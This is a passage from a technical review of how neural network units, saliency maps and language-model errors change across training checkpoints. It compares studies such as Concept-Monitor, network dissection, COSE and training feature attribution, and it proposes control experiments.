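| VGG16 | 0.01, as recommended | 0, 5, 21, 207 | 1.10, 1.90, 2.06, 2.09 |
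| VGG16 | 0.05 | 3, 12, 13, 14 | 1.89, 1.48, −1.80, −1.80 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.02 | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 1.83, 1.64, 1.59, 1.52 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.5 | 4, 70, 71, 100 | 1.82, 1.32, 1.54, 1.80 |

The VGG16 with the high learning rate lost accuracy and did not regain it in 40 more epochs, and almost all the units in its last convolutional layer responded to backgrounds. InceptionV3 also lost accuracy but recovered within a few epochs. Park and colleagues suggest stopping a training run when the variety of concepts the units respond to falls sharply.

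The figures support this for VGG16, but they don't provide a general threshold. InceptionV3's entropy fell to 1.32 and recovered. ConvNeXt's fell only to 1.52, but Park and colleagues thought it unlikely to recover. They calculated the entropy after reducing the space to two dimensions, so distortion in the layout could affect it.

Their evidence that overfitting slows concept development is weaker. As training accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, units in an overfitted VGG16 moved 39% less than those in a normal one. For ConvNeXt, the difference was only 4.5%, which is hard to interpret without a noise floor. Both figures also measure movement for a given gain in training accuracy, not per epoch. An overfitted network gains training accuracy quickly, so its units could move less over that gain but more per epoch.

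### Do units detect textures before objects?

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) reached a different conclusion from Bau and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise 365 kinds of scene and examined it after epochs 0 (the first), 10 and 39 (the last). The units responded to lines, patterns and textures at first, and many of them later responded to objects and scenes.

Their method describes each unit by its similarity to a list of words. CLIP turns each word i into a list of numbers, f(w_i), and the unit's position is a weighted average of these lists:

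u = Σ_i λ_i f(w_i), with λ_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

Here s_i is the similarity between the unit and word i. The constant T, called the temperature, sets how strongly the best match dominates. If the unit's only possible labels were "striped", with a similarity of 0.30, and "stairs", with 0.28, a temperature of 0.01 would give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights would be 0.51 and 0.49.

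The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Bau and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet without batch normalisation | ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation |
| Training images | 2.4 million | 365,000 |
| Batch size | 256 | 256 |
| Timing | Objects and parts from about 10,000 iterations | Readings after about 1,400, 15,700 and 57,000 iterations |
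| Label | Best match, if its IoU exceeds 0.04 | Closest word, however weak the match |

The studies largely agree on when object detectors appear during training, but disagree about what the units do before then. Khan and colleagues found no object detectors at 1,400 iterations but did find them at 15,700, and Bau's figure of 10,000 lies in between.

The labelling rule could explain much of it. If an early unit responds slightly more to zigzags than to anything else, Khan and colleagues label it "zigzagged", while Bau and colleagues would probably leave it unlabelled. Khan and colleagues do apply a threshold in their bar charts, which show no object or scene detectors after the first epoch. But these charts, like Bau's curve, only count units by category, so they can't show whether the same units switched from detecting textures to detecting objects.

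The evidence on individual units comes from three that Khan and colleagues followed during training. The labels of two shifted towards words for objects, while the third, unit 373, still had a texture label at the end. When the researchers repeated the analysis with network dissection, unit 373's final label was "amphitheatre" instead, so its final category depended on the labelling method.

Khan and colleagues consider the repeat with network dissection consistent with their main result, since all three units started close together and moved apart. But weak matches alone would produce this pattern. If the calculation used the same temperature of 0.01 and Broden's 1,197 concepts, a unit with an IoU of 0.10 for one concept and zero for the rest would have 95% of its weight on that concept. At an IoU of 0.04, Bau's threshold, the concept would get only 4%, and the unit's position would be close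 to the average of all the words. Every unit without a strong match would start in nearly the same place, whether or not it responded to textures.

Network dissection could also miss a texture stage. Broden has 47 textures, several of which contain lines. If the textures are equally common, each covers 2.1% of the pixels in the texture photographs. A unit that fires on 1% of those pixels, spread evenly over ten line-like textures, overlaps each of the ten on 0.1% of the pixels. Its IoU with each is then 0.1/(1 + 2.1 − 0.1), or about 0.03. The unit would respond to line-like textures in general but not count as a detector for any of them.

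The most likely explanation is that many early units respond weakly to a broad range of patterns, which one method labels as a texture and the other leaves unlabelled. Differences between the networks may also matter, since batch normalisation reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet.

The order isn't the same for every task, either. Khan and colleagues took a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet and trained it further to grade eye damage from diabetes, a task that depends on small dots and patterns in the retina. The number of detectors for everyday objects and scenes fell, while the number for textures and materials stayed the same or rose.

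### An experiment to settle the disagreement

For a direct test, researchers would train both networks on the same scene photographs, each with and without batch normalisation and from several random starting points. They would save the networks often during the first 20,000 iterations and record every unit's best texture score and best object score at each checkpoint, using both labelling methods. They would also score all textures together as one concept to catch units that respond to lines in general. Repeating the scoring with shuffled labels would show which scores could arise by chance.

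Counting the units that first pass the test for a texture and later pass it for an object would help decide between Khan and colleagues and Bau and colleagues. If 10% of 512 units detect textures early and 30% detect objects at the end, about 15 units would do both by chance, even if the two were unrelated. A much higher count would support Khan and colleagues, while a count close to 15 would support Bau and colleagues if most of the final object detectors also had no early texture score above chance.

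### Saliency maps as accuracy rises

A saliency map should change when training changes what the network relies on. In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) included this requirement in a score for saliency methods. They consider comparing checkpoints more realistic than randomising weights, because checkpoints are networks that training produces.

The score combines two quantities. Consistency is the similarity between maps when a change to the image, such as flipping it, leaves the network's answer the same. Sensitivity is the difference between maps when the answer changes, either because the image has changed or because the network has trained further. COSE is their harmonic mean:

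COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A method that always returned the same map would have a sensitivity of 0 and therefore a COSE of 0, however consistent it was.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on eight kinds of trained network and five image collections. Grad-CAM had the highest average score (64.7%), just ahead of BlurIG (63.2%), a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image. They also compared the maps from each checkpoint with those from the finished network. For Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one image, the maps became more like the final ones as accuracy rose. For Guided IG, another version of integrated gradients, the correlation between this similarity and accuracy was not significant.

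If a network's saliency maps approach their final form as its accuracy rises, that is weak evidence that the maps follow what the network has learned. The weights approach their final values as training goes on, so any map that depends on them will tend to approach its final form too. Accuracy usually rises over the same period, so the two will be correlated even if the map highlights the wrong pixels.

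A correct map can also score badly on sensitivity. Suppose a network answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and training changes the score from x1 + x2 − 4 to x1 + x2 − 2. At (2, 1), the score rises from −1 to 1, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The gradient is (1, 1) both times because only the constant has changed, so a faithful gradient map should stay the same.

### From noise to a pattern in number theory

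Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, describe a case in which mathematicians already knew where to expect a signal. Qi trained a small convolutional network to predict the rank of elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's rank measures how large its set of rational solutions is.

The network received 1,229 numbers for each curve, one for every prime p below 10,000. Each number measures how the count of the curve's solutions modulo p differs from a typical value of p + 1. Averages over many curves show different patterns for rank 0 and rank 1, especially at small primes, but the difference can't be seen in a single curve. The network was trained on 13,872 curves and correctly classified 99.88% of 3,468 others.

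At three checkpoints, Qi averaged the signed gradients over the held-out curves that the network assigned to each rank. After epoch 1, the averages looked like noise. By epoch 4, they formed smooth curves, with roughly opposite values for the two ranks and oscillations at primes below about 4,000. By epoch 7, the largest values were mostly at primes below 2,000.

The final map therefore matches the region where the two ranks differ most. Qi claims only that the network gives weight to that region, not that it discovered the pattern independently. In a separate test, a small transformer that was given only the first 100 primes, up to 541, reached 99.51%. Small primes are therefore enough for the task, but the convolutional network might still use larger ones. Replacing its inputs above 2,000 with their averages would test this.

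The shift towards small primes is harder to interpret because Qi divided each map by its own largest value. If only the gradients at small primes grow, the large primes appear to fade even though the network is as sensitive to them as before.

The averages may also change because the network assigns different curves to each rank at different checkpoints. Averaging over the same curves at every checkpoint would remove this effect.

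### Errors that disappear from a language model

Tan and colleagues followed the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think through the training that came after it had learned to predict text. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example answers. The next, direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

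They started with instructions, such as a ban on commas, that the model had failed to follow after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. At each later checkpoint, they split the model's preference for the wrong token over a better one into shares from the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far. A positive share favours the wrong token, and a negative share favours the better one.

The preference for the wrong token fell steadily on average. The shares changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and dropped again between 8,000 and 10,000, mainly those of the request and the answer so far. The instruction's share fell more gradually. Preference optimisation moved all three shares further towards the better token, and reinforcement learning changed them less.

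Tan and colleagues conclude that early fine-tuning made the model attend more to the task and rely less on continuing its own text. But the largest change came right after the checkpoint they had used to select the failures, where a drop by chance is most likely. The later drop between 8,000 and 10,000 is harder to explain by chance.

Selecting failures at step 8,000 and following them forwards and backwards through training would help separate the two explanations. If the preference for the wrong token were also weaker just before step 8,000, the selection would account for part of the change.

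The method calculates the shares by dividing up the model's preference, so the close match between the two is not independent confirmation. When the preference falls, at least some of the shares usually have to fall too. To confirm that the instruction had gained influence, researchers could remove it from the prompt at each checkpoint and measure how much the preference changed.

Researchers can also follow learned features through training, but comparing features from separate sparse autoencoders is difficult. Two autoencoders may divide similar activations into different patterns, so a feature could seem new only because the earlier autoencoder had divided it up differently. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for several checkpoints together:

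a_t ≈ b_t + Σ_j f_j d_j,t

This is the sparse autoencoder's formula with separate activations, constants and patterns for each checkpoint t. For a given input, the strength f_j of feature j is the same at every checkpoint. If the pattern d_j,t is close to zero at early checkpoints and large at later ones, the feature appeared in between, though this doesn't show what caused it.

### Finding out why a unit changed

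If a dog detector appears between two checkpoints, the cause could be the dog photographs, a change in the learning rate or an earlier change in another layer. One way to find out is to train a second network with one thing changed.

Khan and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, except that one used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. The two networks detected similar concepts early on but diverged after epoch 5. At the end, the adversarially trained network had 30 colour detectors and 1 dog detector, while the ordinary one had 2 colour detectors and 15 dog detectors.

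Adversarial training probably caused the difference, since the settings were otherwise the same. Khan and colleagues report the same pattern in several trained networks. They suggest that the altered pixels disrupt the fine detail needed to recognise objects more than they disrupt colours, though the comparison alone doesn't test that explanation.

The units' concepts had become more varied in successful runs, so researchers also tried to cause this change by adding a term to the loss that rewarded variety. In ResNet-18, accuracy on scenes rose from 47.48% to 48.33%, and the number of interpretable units rose from about 106 to 148. In ResNet-50, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, less than the reported variation of 0.44 points in the original network, and the number of interpretable units fell from about 544 to 361. More varied concepts may therefore help a little in some networks, but they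 don't always come with more interpretable units.

### Tracing a prediction to part of a training image

Training a new network for every possible cause is expensive. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use gradients to estimate which parts of which training images affected a prediction:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a test image with respect to all the network's weights.
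2. Do the same for a training image.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two gradients.
4. Take the gradient of that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels, and display it as a saliency map.

The similarity shows whether a training step on one image would also help with the other. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients are (3, 4) for the training image and (4, 3) for the test image. Both gradients have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A small step that lowers the loss on the training image by 0.01 would lower the loss on the test image by about 0.0096. If the similarity were negative, the step would make the test prediction worse.

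Bacha and George first check the idea on a linear model for which they can calculate the correct answer. The model has to learn y = x1 + x2. In every training example except one, x2 is zero. The exception is (0, c), and the model's prediction for a test point (0, t) is

t × c² / (c² + λ)

where λ is a penalty on large weights. With c = 2, λ = 1 and t = 3, the prediction is 2.4. All of it comes from the x2 value of that one example, as the attribution correctly shows.

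Bacha and George then fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on photographs of 20 kinds of object. For a training photograph that contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. An ordinary saliency map of the test image couldn't show this, because it doesn't involve the training images. They also tested their maps by masking parts of the training images and retraining the network.

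The examples show that the maps depend on the test image, but not that the network first learned about dogs from the highlighted region. Its earlier training on ImageNet included many images of dogs, and the method didn't cover that training. The gradients also come from the finished network, so they estimate the effect of one more training step rather than that of the steps that produced the network.

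The same calculation could help explain a change in a record of training. Suppose a dog detector appears between iterations 8,000 and 10,000. One could load the checkpoint from iteration 8,000 and replace the loss on the test image with the negative of the unit's average activation on dog photographs, so that a lower value means a stronger response. The maps would then highlight the parts of the training images that were most likely to strengthen the unit at that point.

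One could test the result by restarting training at 8,000 iterations twice, once with those regions covered and once with random regions of the same size covered. If the detector appeared later or not at all in the first run but on time in the second, the highlighted regions probably helped to produce it. Repeating both runs with the training images in a different order would show how much the timing varies by chance.
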